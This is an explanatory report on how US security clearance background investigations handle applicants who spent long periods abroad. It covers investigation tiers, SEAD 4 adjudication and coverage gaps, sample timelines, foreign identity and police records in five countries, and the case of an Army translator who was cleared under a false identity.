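# Background Investigations of Security Clearance Applicants Who Have Lived Long Outside the United States

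## How a background investigation works

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Before that decision, investigators conduct a background investigation, in which they collect records and interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. Other officials then weigh the findings and grant or refuse eligibility, a step called adjudication.

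More than 100 federal departments and agencies take part, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 percent of the investigations. About two dozen other agencies, including the FBI, the State Department and several intelligence agencies, run their own.

The checks work best for applicants who have spent their lives in the United States. When people grew up, studied or worked abroad, much of the evidence about them is hard for American investigators to reach, so their cases tend to take longer and turn up less. These problems are easier to see by comparison with a case that goes smoothly. Suppose an engineer who grew up in Ohio and went to college in Michigan accepts a job at a defense contractor that requires a Top Secret clearance.

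### Sponsorship and the questionnaire

The engineer must be a US citizen, and a government agency must sponsor the request because the job requires classified access, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) wrote at the RAND Corporation for the government. As a narrow exception to the citizenship rule, the State Department has allowed foreign nationals with special expertise to get limited access for a specific program or contract. If the applicant works for a contractor, the company starts the paperwork.

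The sponsor also decides how deep the investigation goes, based on how much harm a person in that job could do. The government has long sorted investigations into five tiers, with Tier 3 leading to a Secret clearance and Tier 5 to Top Secret, but it is now merging them into three. The Low tier covers low-risk jobs and basic access to buildings and computers. Moderate covers Confidential and Secret clearances, and High covers Top Secret and the most closely held intelligence. Both also cover "public trust" jobs, which involve no secrets but in which misconduct could do real damage. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of the reform. The remaining investigating agencies have until the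 end of September 2027, so both systems are in use for now.

After receiving a conditional job offer, the engineer fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the questionnaire for national security positions. It covers places lived, jobs held, foreign travel, close associates, and foreign nationals to whom the applicant has ties of affection, influence, common interest or obligation. The engineer certifies that the answers are true, signs releases that permit institutions to hand over records, and gives fingerprints. A successor form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, has simpler questions and will eventually fill in some answers from earlier investigations. DCSA began using it in April 2026, but only for the updates that cleared people file every five years, and collected just over 300 in the first quarter of use. The Performance Accountability Council plans to have it in use for every kind of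 case by September 2027. Until then, most new applicants will still fill in the SF-86.

Investigators also use the form to plan their work. Each address, employer and school on it becomes a lead, which is one task that someone has to carry out. An investigation therefore depends heavily on the applicant's own account, and officials treat a deliberate omission as serious in itself, often more serious than what the applicant left out.

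### Records, the interview and the field

Investigators start with the searches that don't require talking to anyone. They run the applicant's name and fingerprints through government and commercial databases, pull a credit report, and search the files that federal agencies hold, which is called a "national agency check". If the early results are clean, the sponsor may grant interim eligibility while the investigation continues. Agencies across the federal government similarly let about 80 percent of new workers start on a preliminary determination, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. The preliminary step took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs in the spring of 2026.

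Then an investigator interviews the engineer, in person or by video, to confirm, expand and clarify the questionnaire answers. The investigator might ask why the engineer left a job after four months or who the foreign roommate was. Nobody passes or fails this interview. Walsh and colleagues stress that investigators do not make the clearance decision, and that they record mitigating facts as well as worrying ones.

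Meanwhile, other investigators follow leads in the field. Several may work on one case at once, each near a place the applicant listed. DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process* lists the places the agency may search (police, courts, employers, schools, creditors) and the people it may approach (friends, co-workers, landlords, family, neighbors). The investigators ask these people to confirm where the applicant lived, worked or studied, and then ask about the applicant's character and conduct. Investigations for more sensitive jobs go deeper, mostly in this fieldwork. Depending on the type of investigation, DCSA either sends an employer a written inquiry or has an investigator visit in person. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies add a polygraph, and sometimes a medical or psychological evaluation.

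When the leads are in, the investigators submit a report of investigation, and their part is over.

### The decision

Most agencies adjudicate their own cases. DCSA adjudicates for the Defense Department, so one agency both investigates and adjudicates the engineer's case, though these are separate jobs. The adjudicator usually works from the file, without having met the applicant or the neighbors.

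Adjudicators throughout the executive branch apply the same rules, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the clearance system as Security Executive Agent, issued them. The 13 guidelines cover matters such as debt, drug use, criminal conduct and foreign influence, which is the concern that someone could use an applicant's foreign ties to pressure them. Very few problems disqualify an applicant automatically. Adjudicators judge the "whole person", weighing how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was at the time and whether it is likely to recur.

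At the end of the process, adjudicators may grant eligibility only when the information demonstrates that doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States". Unlike a criminal court, which acquits when it has a reasonable doubt, they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security and refuse eligibility.

SEAD 4 requires "an affirmative determination" that the person is an acceptable risk, reached by examining "a sufficient period" of the person's life. A lack of derogatory information, the term for facts that count against an applicant, is therefore not enough. For example, two files might contain no derogatory information, but investigators searched the records of six courts and spoke to nine people for the first, and searched one court's records and spoke to two people for the second. Only the first file gives much reason to think that there was nothing to find,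 and the second may not support an affirmative determination.

According to DCSA, a sponsoring agency may decide against an applicant at any point in the investigation, but it may make a final favorable decision only once the investigation is complete.

This standard is awkward to apply, however, because no record or witness proves loyalty, and this matters for people with foreign pasts. On allegiance, the first guideline, SEAD 4 states that "there is no positive test", only negative indicators. In practice, the adjudicator's affirmative finding depends on investigators examining a long enough period of the applicant's life, from enough perspectives, without finding warning signs, so it is only as reliable as the investigation. Officials can still grant eligibility when the investigation fell short of the standard, but they must record the case as an exception.

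A favorable decision makes the engineer eligible for access, but actual access also requires a sponsored job that needs it and a signed nondisclosure agreement. From then on, the engineer is subject to continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert officials to new arrests, debts and the like. Periodic reinvestigations used to serve this purpose, but DCSA stopped offering them, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

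### Naturalized citizens

The formal process is the same if the engineer is a naturalized citizen. Applicants must be US citizens, regardless of how or when they acquired citizenship. SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination based on national origin. Walsh and colleagues add that the government keeps no blacklist of countries, that dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone, and that the common guidelines do not require dual citizens to give up a second nationality or a foreign passport. Individual agencies may set further requirements for sensitive posts.

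Naturalized applicants go through the same process as other applicants but will probably face more questions about foreign influence and foreign preference, according to *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances*, a help page from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. Those questions concern what investigators find. A separate difficulty is that investigators are unable to look for some information, which can affect a native-born American who spent a decade overseas just as much.

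### What the checks take for granted

Each of the steps above depends on conditions that Ohio happens to meet. The table lists these conditions.

| Check | What investigators want to learn | What has to hold for the check to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and police records | Arrests and charges | Local police pass arrests on to databases that US officials can search |
| Court records | Convictions, lawsuits, bankruptcies | Courts index their files by name and open them to an investigator |
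| Credit report | Debts, defaults, past addresses | The applicant has borrowed and paid bills in the US for years |
| Schools | Attendance, degrees, discipline | The registrar answers a US inquiry and honors the signed release |
| Employers | Dates, performance, reasons for leaving | The firm still exists, and a former supervisor is reachable and free to talk |
| Landlords and neighbors | Residence, habits, visitors | An investigator may lawfully go to the address, knock and ask |
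| Friends and co-workers | Character, conduct, associations | They can speak candidly to a US official without fear of their own government |

When an applicant has lived outside the United States for a long time, the usual checks can fail in two ways. Some fail visibly, as when an employer never replies and the investigator notes that the lead is still open. Others appear to succeed. A credit bureau will return a spotless report on someone who opened a first American account 18 months ago, and a search of US fingerprint files will come back clear for someone who arrived at age 30. Both results are accurate, but neither covers the years abroad. An adjudicator who reads "no record" therefore has to ask which years and places the search could have covered. The same caution applies to an interim clearance that rests mostly on such searches.

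The last two rows of the table depend on people and on the investigator's standing. Inside the United States, a federal employee or contractor with credentials can visit an apartment building unannounced and talk to whoever answers the door, including people the applicant never named. That freedom is valuable because applicants choose their listed references and are likely to choose friendly ones.

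### How long an ordinary case takes

The newest official figures cover April to June 2026, the third quarter of the government's fiscal year. The Performance Accountability Council now includes all cases in its averages, whereas agencies had since 2004 reported the average time for only the fastest 90 percent. Its figures for DCSA cover only the investigation. The best guide to the whole wait in a case like the engineer's is what DCSA told contractors at a meeting later in the year, which ClearanceJobs reported.

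| Average days, 2026 | Top Secret or other high-risk | Secret or other moderate-risk |
|---|---|---|
| DCSA investigation, all cases | 82 | 57 |
| DCSA investigation, fastest 90 percent | 67 | 49 |
| Contractor employees, start to decision, all cases | 243 | 197 |
| All agencies, start to decision, fastest 90 percent (January to March) | 148 | 85 |

Investigations have become much faster. The fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases averaged 157 days in the summer of 2025. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, initiation took 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. Intelligence agencies are slower, averaging nine to twelve months according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

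The backlog has started to grow again. DCSA had about 121,000 open cases in the spring quarter, up from 101,000 in the quarter before, but still fewer than half of the 259,000 it had in the summer of 2024. The Performance Accountability Council puts the number above 152,000 in its supplement for the same quarter and does not explain the difference. It attributes the rise to a surge in requests and to follow-up work on continuous vetting alerts.

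All these numbers may be unreliable. GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness statistics it sampled from 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of what the government had published since 2020 understated the real wait. Officials have since corrected the main error, which was in how the times were calculated.

Counting every case, not just the fastest 90 percent, makes it possible to estimate how long the slowest tenth took. If the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations averaged 67 days and all of them together averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged roughly 220. For moderate-risk cases the figure is about 130. The council does not give separate figures for applicants who have lived abroad, but they are probably common in that slowest tenth. The State Department has listed "coverage of extensive overseas activities" among the usual causes of delay, along with incomplete forms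 and bad fingerprints, and DCSA's *FAQs* warn that foreign contacts and extensive travel can lengthen a case. An applicant who has spent ten years in another country would do better to plan for an investigation of about 220 days than one of 82.

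## Which years must be checked, and what counts as a gap

Each type of check covers a set number of years, and investigators look at earlier years only if a problem leads them there. Someone who moved to the United States at 15 and applies at 40 may therefore have no foreign years to check, while an American who returned from Berlin last month may have several.

### How far back each check goes

The government does not publish its current rules in full. According to William Henderson, a former federal clearance investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, most investigations still follow standards from 2012 that are labeled "For Official Use Only". The replacement standards date from May 2022, but the government's *Personnel Vetting Policy Index* lists them as "to be posted soon".

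Older public documents give most of the periods that investigators must check. For Top Secret, the fullest list is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attachment B to Subpart B of Part 147*, a 1998 rule that was still in the Code in August 2026. It covers the Single Scope Background Investigation, which DCSA's *Position Designation Investigation Type Chart* (2017) matches to today's Tier 5. For Secret, Henderson listed the periods for the two investigations that Tier 3 later replaced (ClearanceJobs, 2011). When Tier 3 was introduced, he wrote in ClearanceJobs that it closely resembled the broader of the two, so the table uses that one.

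| Check | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Police records where the applicant lived, worked or studied | 5 years | 10 years |
| Employers | 5 years, by written inquiry | 7 years, with interviews for each job of six months or more |
| Schools | 5 years, by written inquiry | Latest or most important degree, plus interviews if study was the main activity in the last 3 years |
| References | 5 years, by written inquiry | 7 years between four people, at least two of whom the investigator finds |
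| Neighbors | None | 3 years |
| Credit | 7 years | 7 years |
| Former spouses | None | Anyone divorced in the last 10 years |

These figures are probably close to current practice. In 2024 Henderson gave much the same range for the 2012 standards: three, five, seven or ten years, sometimes longer, depending on the check and the tier. It is less clear what periods will apply as agencies move to the new tiers, because the chart of those tiers in the Interior Business Center's *The Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards* doesn't give any.

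A few checks have no time limit, so a foreign childhood shows up in the file even when investigators don't cover those years. For a Top Secret applicant born abroad, investigators confirm US citizenship directly with the authority that registered it. They also verify the citizenship or legal status of foreign-born parents, siblings, children and spouses.

Henderson's 2011 list includes a check with Interpol, the international police organization, for civilians who had lived outside the United States for six months or more in the past five to ten years. The Top Secret rule requires investigators to confirm what the applicant did during any period of unemployment longer than 60 days. Someone who left a job in Seoul and traveled around Asia for three months would need a record or a person to confirm the trip.

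The Code of Federal Regulations allows investigators, "where appropriate", to shorten a period so that it starts at the applicant's 18th birthday, but does not require them to. The shortened period must still cover at least two years. For the five-year period, Henderson writes that an applicant under 20 needs two years of coverage, and one between 20 and 23 needs coverage back to age 18. A 21-year-old who moved to the United States at 17 would therefore have no foreign years to check. The rule can also help older applicants with the longer checks. For example, a 25-year-old's ten-year police check could shrink to seven years.

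The longest periods that investigators must check used to be longer. Under an older Defense Department rule, *Appendix A to Part 154* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the most thorough investigation covered the previous 15 years or the time since the applicant's 18th birthday, whichever was shorter. If the applicant had lived abroad for more than a year, investigators had to try to check the foreign schools and employers.

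### What counts as a significant gap

When an agency clears someone despite a seriously incomplete investigation, it records an exception called a deviation. In an appendix to SEAD 4, the Security Executive Agent defines a deviation as eligibility "granted or continued" despite a "significant gap" in the investigation's coverage (the period of time) or scope (the kinds of checks).

Only the latest five years that the investigation covers matter for a gap in time. It is significant if those years include a "complete lack of coverage for a period of six months" or more.

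The word "complete" in this definition means weak coverage is different from none. If an investigator reaches one former roommate who can describe the applicant's year in Toronto, that year has some coverage, although SEAD 4 sets no minimum for how much is enough. "A period of six months" suggests a single stretch, so four separate two-month trips would probably not add up to a gap. Because of the five-year limit, if 2018 went unchecked, it would not be a significant gap for someone applying at the end of 2026, even though the Top Secret police check goes back to 2016.

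A gap in scope is significant if a whole type of check is missing. SEAD 4 gives employment checks, a financial review and the interview with the applicant as examples. The missing check has to be "relevant", so a person who never married does not have a gap for lack of an interview with a former spouse. It also has to be missing "in its entirety". If an applicant has had three employers and only the one in Lagos never answers, the employment check is incomplete but not entirely missing. If all three employers were in Lagos and none answered, the whole check would be missing.

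Henderson seems to read this part more broadly. In a February 2026 article for ClearanceJobs, he wrote that an applicant may need a deviation when a recent employer, school or neighborhood no longer exists, for example after a natural disaster. On a strict reading, the applicant would need one only if there were no other employer, school or neighborhood to check. SEAD 4 does not settle the question, and agencies could reasonably differ.

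The definition can also miss years that the investigation did not cover, as with the newcomer whose clean credit report goes back only 18 months. Because investigators did carry out a financial review, that type of check is not missing, and an adjudicator could accept the file without recording an exception.

### Who grants a deviation, and what goes on record

SEAD 4 has two other exceptions that are easy to confuse with a deviation. An agency grants a waiver when it knows of a serious problem but the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the security concern. It grants a clearance with a condition, such as extra monitoring or limits on access, when it can only partly resolve a problem. Both deal with something investigators found, whereas a deviation deals with something they were unable to look into and implies nothing bad about the applicant. All federal agencies have had the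 authority to make exceptions since June 2017 (ClearanceJobs, 2017).

SEAD 4 mentions "approval authorities" only for waivers. It names no official for deviations, so the decision falls to the agency that adjudicates the case. Unlike with a waiver, the agency doesn't have to show that the benefit outweighs the risk, but it must still meet the usual standard for a clearance, which is difficult when the doubt comes from missing information.

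An applicant also cannot claim a deviation, because SEAD 4 creates no right that an applicant could enforce. The agency uses the label only when it has decided to grant or continue eligibility, so someone it turns down for lack of coverage doesn't receive one.

The agency must enter the decision and the exception in one of the government's clearance databases, where SEAD 4 assigns deviations the letter D. *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), a memo from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the government's personnel office, told agencies to leave exception codes off cases that met the revised investigative standards. The aim was to protect reciprocity, one agency's acceptance of another's clearance. An employee with a D on file might therefore face new questions when changing agencies.

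The same memo made gaps somewhat easier to avoid by allowing investigators to interview references by phone or video. A former colleague who can vouch for an applicant's two years in Tokyo therefore doesn't have to live near an investigator.

### Old years, unchecked years and current ties

The term "foreign background" can refer to four different situations, though people often treat them as a single problem. A hypothetical applicant illustrates all four. She grew up in Brazil, moved to Texas in 2008 and later became a US citizen. She worked for a contractor on a US Army base in Germany from 2021 to 2023, then spent two years at a company in Singapore. She returned to Texas in 2025, applied for a clearance at the end of 2026, and calls her parents in Brazil every Sunday.

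Her childhood falls outside every period in the table. Investigators will confirm her citizenship, but they are not required to find her school in São Paulo, and its absence from the file does not count as a gap.

Her two years in Germany fall inside the period, but investigators can check them. According to Henderson, US military bases are the one place abroad where American investigators can work normally, and DCSA periodically sends investigators to the major bases for several weeks at a time. If they talk to her supervisor and her neighbors on the base, they will have checked those years the same way they would check years in Texas.

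The gap may be her time in Singapore. If nobody can confirm what she did there, the investigation has a complete lack of coverage for two of the last five years, and the agency could clear her only with a deviation.

Her parents raise a separate question of foreign influence, which concerns her life today and would remain open even if investigators covered every month of the past decade. Under SEAD 4, adjudicators consider who her relatives are, what they do and which country they live in. They also consider whether her loyalties in the United States are deep enough that she would resolve any conflict of interest in its favor.

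These problems call for different evidence. To close the gap, the applicant from Texas needs people or records that can confirm her time in Singapore. A former boss who saw her at work every day might be enough for that, but would not help with the question about her parents. As she spends more years in Texas, less of her time in Singapore will fall within the five-year window, but the question about her parents will be the same in 2031 as it is now.

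An applicant can also have a serious gap but hardly any foreign ties, such as a native-born American who returns from Singapore with no foreign relatives, friends or property. Henderson notes that even then, a long stay abroad can raise concerns under the guidelines on foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities, the last of which covers work for foreign employers.

### The Americans at Oxford

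Henderson's 2026 article describes a group close to that reverse case. In 2025 several people came to him while preparing for government jobs in AI policy or AI safety that required clearances. All were native-born US citizens who had gone to the University of Oxford and spent the previous four to five years in Britain. Most had just returned or were still there, and most did not know that an agency could refuse them a clearance simply because they had recently spent so long abroad.

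Henderson thought they would need deviations and doubted that any agency would grant one when the gap covered most of the past five years. He called these cases extreme. More often, he wrote, the problem affects students back from a year abroad, employees returning from long postings with international companies, and Peace Corps volunteers who have served two years. A student on a full academic year in Madrid could easily pass the six-month mark.

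Henderson's account helps separate the effect of the gap from that of nationality, because these applicants were American from birth, had lived in one of the closest US allies, and still faced possible refusal. But it is weak evidence of what agencies do. Henderson doesn't report how any of the cases ended, and people who expect trouble are the most likely to hire a consultant. His prediction is also hard to test, because SEAD 4 requires agencies to report each year how many waivers they grant under the Bond Amendment but has no similar requirement for deviations.

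A gap is not certain in a case like this, either. An Oxford graduate has probably spent time with other Americans who have since gone home, and Henderson advises returning applicants to list such people on the questionnaire. If one of them can describe the applicant's life in 2023, that year has at least some coverage.

### Three timelines

The following three hypothetical researchers all apply for a Top Secret clearance on December 1, 2026. All are over 30, so the 18th-birthday rule doesn't affect them. The five-year window for a significant gap starts on December 1, 2021, and the ten-year police check goes back to December 1, 2016.

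The first was born in Chicago, moved to Oxford on October 1, 2021, and returned exactly five years later. She was abroad for 58 of the last 60 months. If nobody can confirm what she did there, she has a significant gap. It would last until April 2031, four and a half years after her return, when less than six months of her stay in Britain would remain in the window. In effect she faces a waiting period, although it comes from her own record and not from a rule about a whole group.

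The second grew up in Poland and came to the United States in August 2014 to start a doctorate. He finished in 2019, received a green card (permanent residence) in March 2021 and became a citizen in September 2026.

He followed the ordinary route in section 316 of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which requires five years of continuous residence in the United States after a person gets a green card, and physical presence for at least 30 months of that time. An absence of more than six months but less than a year breaks the continuity unless the applicant can show that he did not give up his US residence. An absence of a year or more breaks it, with narrow exceptions.

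These rules make a recent gap unlikely. Anyone who naturalizes this way has had a home in the United States for at least five years and has usually not left for more than six months at a time. Many have been in the country much longer, because years on a student or work visa don't count toward the five that the law requires, though investigators do count them as time in the United States. This researcher has lived in the United States for more than 12 years. Although he spent his whole childhood abroad and became a citizen less than three months before applying, he may have no significant gap. The old 15-year rule would have covered his last years in Poland.

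The third researcher also grew up abroad, but arrived with a green card in August 2025 and became a citizen in October 2026. A few provisions of the Act allow naturalization this quickly. One, for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence work, waives the five-year requirement but still requires one year of continuous residence, and no more than five people a year can use it. The Act also sets no minimum period of residence for some people who serve in the US military during hostilities and some spouses of Americans stationed abroad.

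The table shows how many months each of them spent outside the United States during the periods that matter.

| Period before December 1, 2026 | Chicago native back from Oxford | Doctoral student from Poland | Fast-track citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (neighbors) | 34 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| 5 years (significant gap) | 58 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| 7 years (employers and references) | 60 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 68 of 84 |
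| 10 years (police records) | 60 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 104 of 120 |

The fast-track citizen and the Chicago native are in a similar position under the five-year test, though the Chicago native has the larger potential gap. The longer checks are worse for the fast-track citizen. The Chicago native lived in the United States for the first half of the ten-year period, so investigators can search American police records and talk to people who knew her then. The fast-track citizen has only 16 months of life in the United States for them to examine. He is also more likely to have close family abroad, which raises the separate question of foreign influence.

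Some difficulties remain even on the ordinary route. Suppose a fourth researcher arrived with a green card in the fall of 2021 and became a citizen just before applying. The five-year window would contain no long period abroad, but the researcher would have been abroad for about two of the seven years of employment to be checked and five of the ten years of police records. Missing information from those earlier years would not amount to a significant gap in time, and the agency might not need a deviation. The adjudicator would still have to decide whether five years in the United States was "a sufficient period" of the applicant's life to judge.

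Marriage to a US citizen can also shorten the ordinary route. Under section 319 of the Act, a permanent resident who has been living with a citizen spouse may naturalize after three years, with 18 months of physical presence. Someone who arrived with the green card and applied for a clearance right after becoming a citizen would have spent nearly two of the last five years abroad.

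## Records and references from another country

For the years an applicant spent abroad, investigators need records of who the person is and what they did, and people who knew them at the time, just as they would for years spent in the United States. Foreign records raise four questions: whether the record exists, whether the office or company that holds it will release it, whether anyone can confirm that it is genuine, and whether a clean result means the same thing as it would in the United States.

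The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Visa* pages are the best public guide to foreign records. They describe which birth, marriage, police and court records people can get in each country and what a valid one looks like. Applicants for immigrant visas have to submit these records, but students and temporary workers usually don't. Someone who first came to the United States for a doctorate may therefore have arrived without showing a police certificate to any American official.

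The table compares five countries from which AI researchers often come.

| Country | Proof of birth | Police certificate | Court records |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National or local registers | From a national police records office | From the court that tried the case |
| Canada | Provincial registers | From the national police, by fingerprint | From the court that convicted the person |
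| India | Official certificates for births after April 1, 1970 | From a passport office, or a consulate abroad | Procedure differs by court |
| China | Notary's certificate, issued after a review of other papers | Notary's certificate, issued after a review of a police document | Notary's certificate for a judgment the applicant supplies |
| Iran | Identity booklet | Exists, but US officials cannot verify it | Exist, but US officials cannot verify them |

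### Identity and birth

Investigators establish identity first, because they search for most other records by name and date of birth. This is simple in England and Wales, where the General Register Office sells copies of birth certificates for £12.50, and the long version names the parents. Canada's provinces and territories keep their own registers, and some issue wallet-sized certificates that the U.S. State Department rejects because they omit the parents' names.

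India requires the registration of every birth after April 1, 1970, and the U.S. State Department treats certificates for earlier births as unavailable. Most researchers applying now were born after that date, but many of their parents were born before it, and investigators also check parents' status in Top Secret cases. If someone born after 1970 can't get a certificate, the department asks for a local authority's statement that none is available. It then accepts substitutes, such as a school-leaving certificate or a sworn statement from a parent or older relative. If no living relative witnessed the birth, it may accept the applicant's own sworn statement, which doesn't independently confirm what the applicant has already told the government.

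In China, a notary issues a birth certificate after seeing a hospital document, a police household record, or a letter from a neighborhood office or an employer's personnel department. The certificate could therefore be based on a record from the day of birth or on a letter written 30 years later.

Iran's identity booklet, the *shenasnameh*, contains more than an American birth certificate. It lists parents, spouses and children, and registry officials record later changes in it, such as a new name. Recent booklets have watermarks and a bar code, while older ones are handwritten, with a photograph stuck to the page and stamped. The United States cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 1980, so it has no embassy in Tehran to ask the registry about a doubtful booklet.

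A record can also be missing for innocent reasons. Until 2006, Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs in India did not have to register their marriages. Iranian law recognizes temporary marriages that clergy perform and the state does not register. An investigator looking for a former spouse to interview could find nothing in either country's official registers even though the applicant had been married.

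### The translator with the wrong name

A case from the Iraq war shows that a person can obtain a clearance even when nobody is able to verify his identity. In August 2003 the defense contractor Titan hired an Arabic translator, a naturalized citizen who went by the name Almaliki Nour. He obtained a Secret clearance, then a Top Secret one, and worked with an intelligence group of the 82nd Airborne Division in Iraq, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Army Translator Sentenced to 121 Months' Imprisonment* (2008).

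The Washington Times (2005), citing a criminal complaint, reported that a clearance applicant had told the government the same life story when he applied for citizenship in 1998, when he applied for a clearance in 2003, and in interviews for its renewal in 2005. He said that he was born in Beirut in December 1960, that he had never married, and that his parents died when a shell hit the family home during Lebanon's civil war.

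In the fall of 2005 he changed his account, telling FBI agents that he was a Moroccan named Nourredine Malik, born in November 1959, and that he had a wife and his parents were both alive in Morocco. In his Brooklyn apartment, agents found a Moroccan power of attorney and records of money transfers to a woman in Morocco, which supported the new account. They also found classified documents he had taken from the Army, including coordinates of insurgent positions that US forces were preparing to fire on.

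Most accounts call the Army translator Noureddine Malki, one of several names he used. He pleaded guilty to using a false identity and to possessing the documents. A judge sentenced him to 121 months in prison and revoked his citizenship. An appeals court threw out the sentence because the trial court had started from the wrong sentencing guideline (FindLaw, *US v. Malki*, 2010), and a second judge imposed 108 months. Prosecutors had by then worked on the case for almost seven years, but the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Army Translator Re-sentenced to 108 Months' Imprisonment* (2012) still described his true identity as unknown.

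The false story was hard for a background check to disprove. It left no parents to interview and no house to visit, and the war would have explained any missing Lebanese papers. An investigator who checked his citizenship with the immigration authorities would have found a genuine record of naturalization in 2000, in the name he had given them. Even if investigators could have searched police files in every country for Almaliki Nour, born in Beirut in 1960, and had found no record, they would have learned nothing about the man they were clearing.

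Adjudicators are somewhat reassured when an applicant's forms agree with each other over the years, but one applicant's forms agreed for seven years because he kept repeating the same false details.

KPBS's *Former Army Arabic Translator Eluded Several Filters* (2007) reported that there was no evidence at the time that the translator had harmed the United States. The second judge concluded that he had not been helping insurgents, Newsday reported, though the judge called any security breach in a war zone "extremely serious". The government was hiring Arabic speakers in a hurry at the time. A single case cannot show how often applicants invent an identity, and nothing suggests that it is common. But this case does show that failing to verify identity is worse than other gaps, because every search investigators run under a wrong name may be worthless. If they can't reach an applicant's employer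 in Lagos, they lack information about only one job.

### Police certificates and court files

Most governments will give people a certificate that lists their criminal record or states that they have none. These certificates are the nearest foreign equivalent to an American police check, but what they cover varies a great deal.

A British police certificate is easy to get but can be misread. Under a 1974 law, some convictions expire after a set time. The U.S. State Department warns visa applicants that "No Live Trace" on a certificate means the person has an expired conviction, although an American could well take the phrase to mean that the police found nothing. Visa applicants must also submit the list of convictions that comes with the certificate. The certificate covers cautions, warnings and reprimands as well as convictions, according to the FCDO's *Certificates of good conduct in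 the UK*, a note from Britain's foreign ministry. Britain also offers a basic disclosure, which covers only convictions that have not expired, so someone with an expired theft conviction could submit a genuine basic disclosure that lists no convictions.

Canada also has several kinds of criminal record check. For immigrant visas, the State Department accepts only a fingerprint search of everything in the national police repository. It rejects the check that covers only active records, the one that Canadian police issue for foreign travel, and any check from a city or province. It also asks for copies of the records of pardoned convictions, because Canadian pardons of this kind have no effect under US law.

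In India, citizens get the certificate from a regional passport office, and Indian passport holders abroad get a similar statement from a consulate. India does not allow dual citizenship, so a researcher who has become a US citizen has to apply as a foreigner. Consulates can often provide one in such cases, but not always.

In China, the applicant gets a document from the local police and takes it to a notary, who issues the certificate that foreign governments see. Citizens living in China apply near the address on their household registration booklet, and the procedure differs from city to city, according to the Government of Canada's *How to get a police certificate*. Local police offices can add their own rules and need not publish them, according to *China Police Certificates*, a guide from the immigration law firm Chodorow Law Offices. The firm's *Sample China Police Certificate for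 Submission to U.S. Immigration Authorities* shows that the notary's booklet does not include the police document, so an American official sees only the notary's account of what the police reported.

The U.S. State Department describes Iranian police, court and prison records as "available but unreliable". It doesn't ask immigrants for them because its embassies can't verify them. Iranian consulates abroad also issue police certificates, and these can look quite different from those issued in Iran, which makes forgeries harder to spot.

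Foreign court records can show how serious a known conviction was, but they are little help in finding one that the applicant has not disclosed. In Ohio, an investigator can ask a clerk to search the court's index for a name, but in Britain the person who was on trial writes to the court that heard the case and gives the date and place as precisely as possible. Canada also sends people to the court that convicted them, and in China a notary certifies a judgment that the applicant brings in.

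Even an accurate, complete record may need interpretation. An Iranian conviction for joining a protest has little bearing on whether someone can keep a secret. A clean record is weaker evidence of good conduct in a country where well-connected families can get charges dropped.

An old passport is another piece of evidence for Chinese applicants. China refuses passports to people who are serving a sentence, facing charges or suspected of a crime, so a passport issued in 2018 is some evidence that the holder had no open criminal case that year. China issues brown passports to people whose travel the government sponsors, including educators and performers as well as civil servants. A brown passport is therefore a reason to ask about the trip, but it is hardly derogatory on its own.

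### Degrees, jobs, money and addresses

Degrees are usually the easiest foreign record to confirm. Universities keep lists of their graduates for a long time, and some countries have official services that verify degrees online, such as Hedd in Britain and CHSI in China. Chinese graduates can also have a notary certify their qualifications. Many AI researchers earned their most recent degree in the United States, and that may be the only one the Top Secret rule requires investigators to verify. A degree check can confirm, for example, that someone studied physics in Tehran until 2015, but it doesn't show who paid for the degree or whether the university ever disciplined the student.

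Employment records are less detailed. Chinese notaries issue certificates that briefly describe a person's jobs in China. These might satisfy a visa officer, but an investigator also wants to know why the person left and whether the employer would hire them again, and usually only a former supervisor can answer that. Iranian men have cards that show either their dates of military service or the reason for their exemption. A card can account for a year or two of a man's twenties, but the investigator would still have to ask what the service involved.

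Proof of residence depends on how closely each country tracks its people. Britain has no national identity card. India's Aadhaar card is linked to a file with ten fingerprints and two iris scans, but enrollment is voluntary, and the card proves residence, not citizenship. China's household booklet records a person's official address, though a student or migrant worker may have lived elsewhere for years.

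The State Department's guide does not cover bank accounts or credit histories, because an immigrant doesn't need them to prove a birth or a marriage. An American credit report shows debts even if the applicant never mentioned them. For the years abroad, the nearest substitute is likely to be bank statements provided by the applicant, which cover only the accounts the applicant chooses to disclose.

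### What an official stamp proves

Under an international convention, an official in the issuing country authenticates a document by attaching a certificate called an apostille, which other member countries accept without a further check by their embassies. China joined the convention in November 2023. According to China's State Council, documents eligible for an apostille include birth certificates, academic qualifications and certificates of no criminal record.

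An apostille confirms that the last seal, stamp or signature on a document is authentic, as a guide in China Daily (2023) explains. It does not verify the document's contents, so if a notary in Wuhan certifies a letter from a company that never employed the applicant, the letter can still receive a valid apostille.

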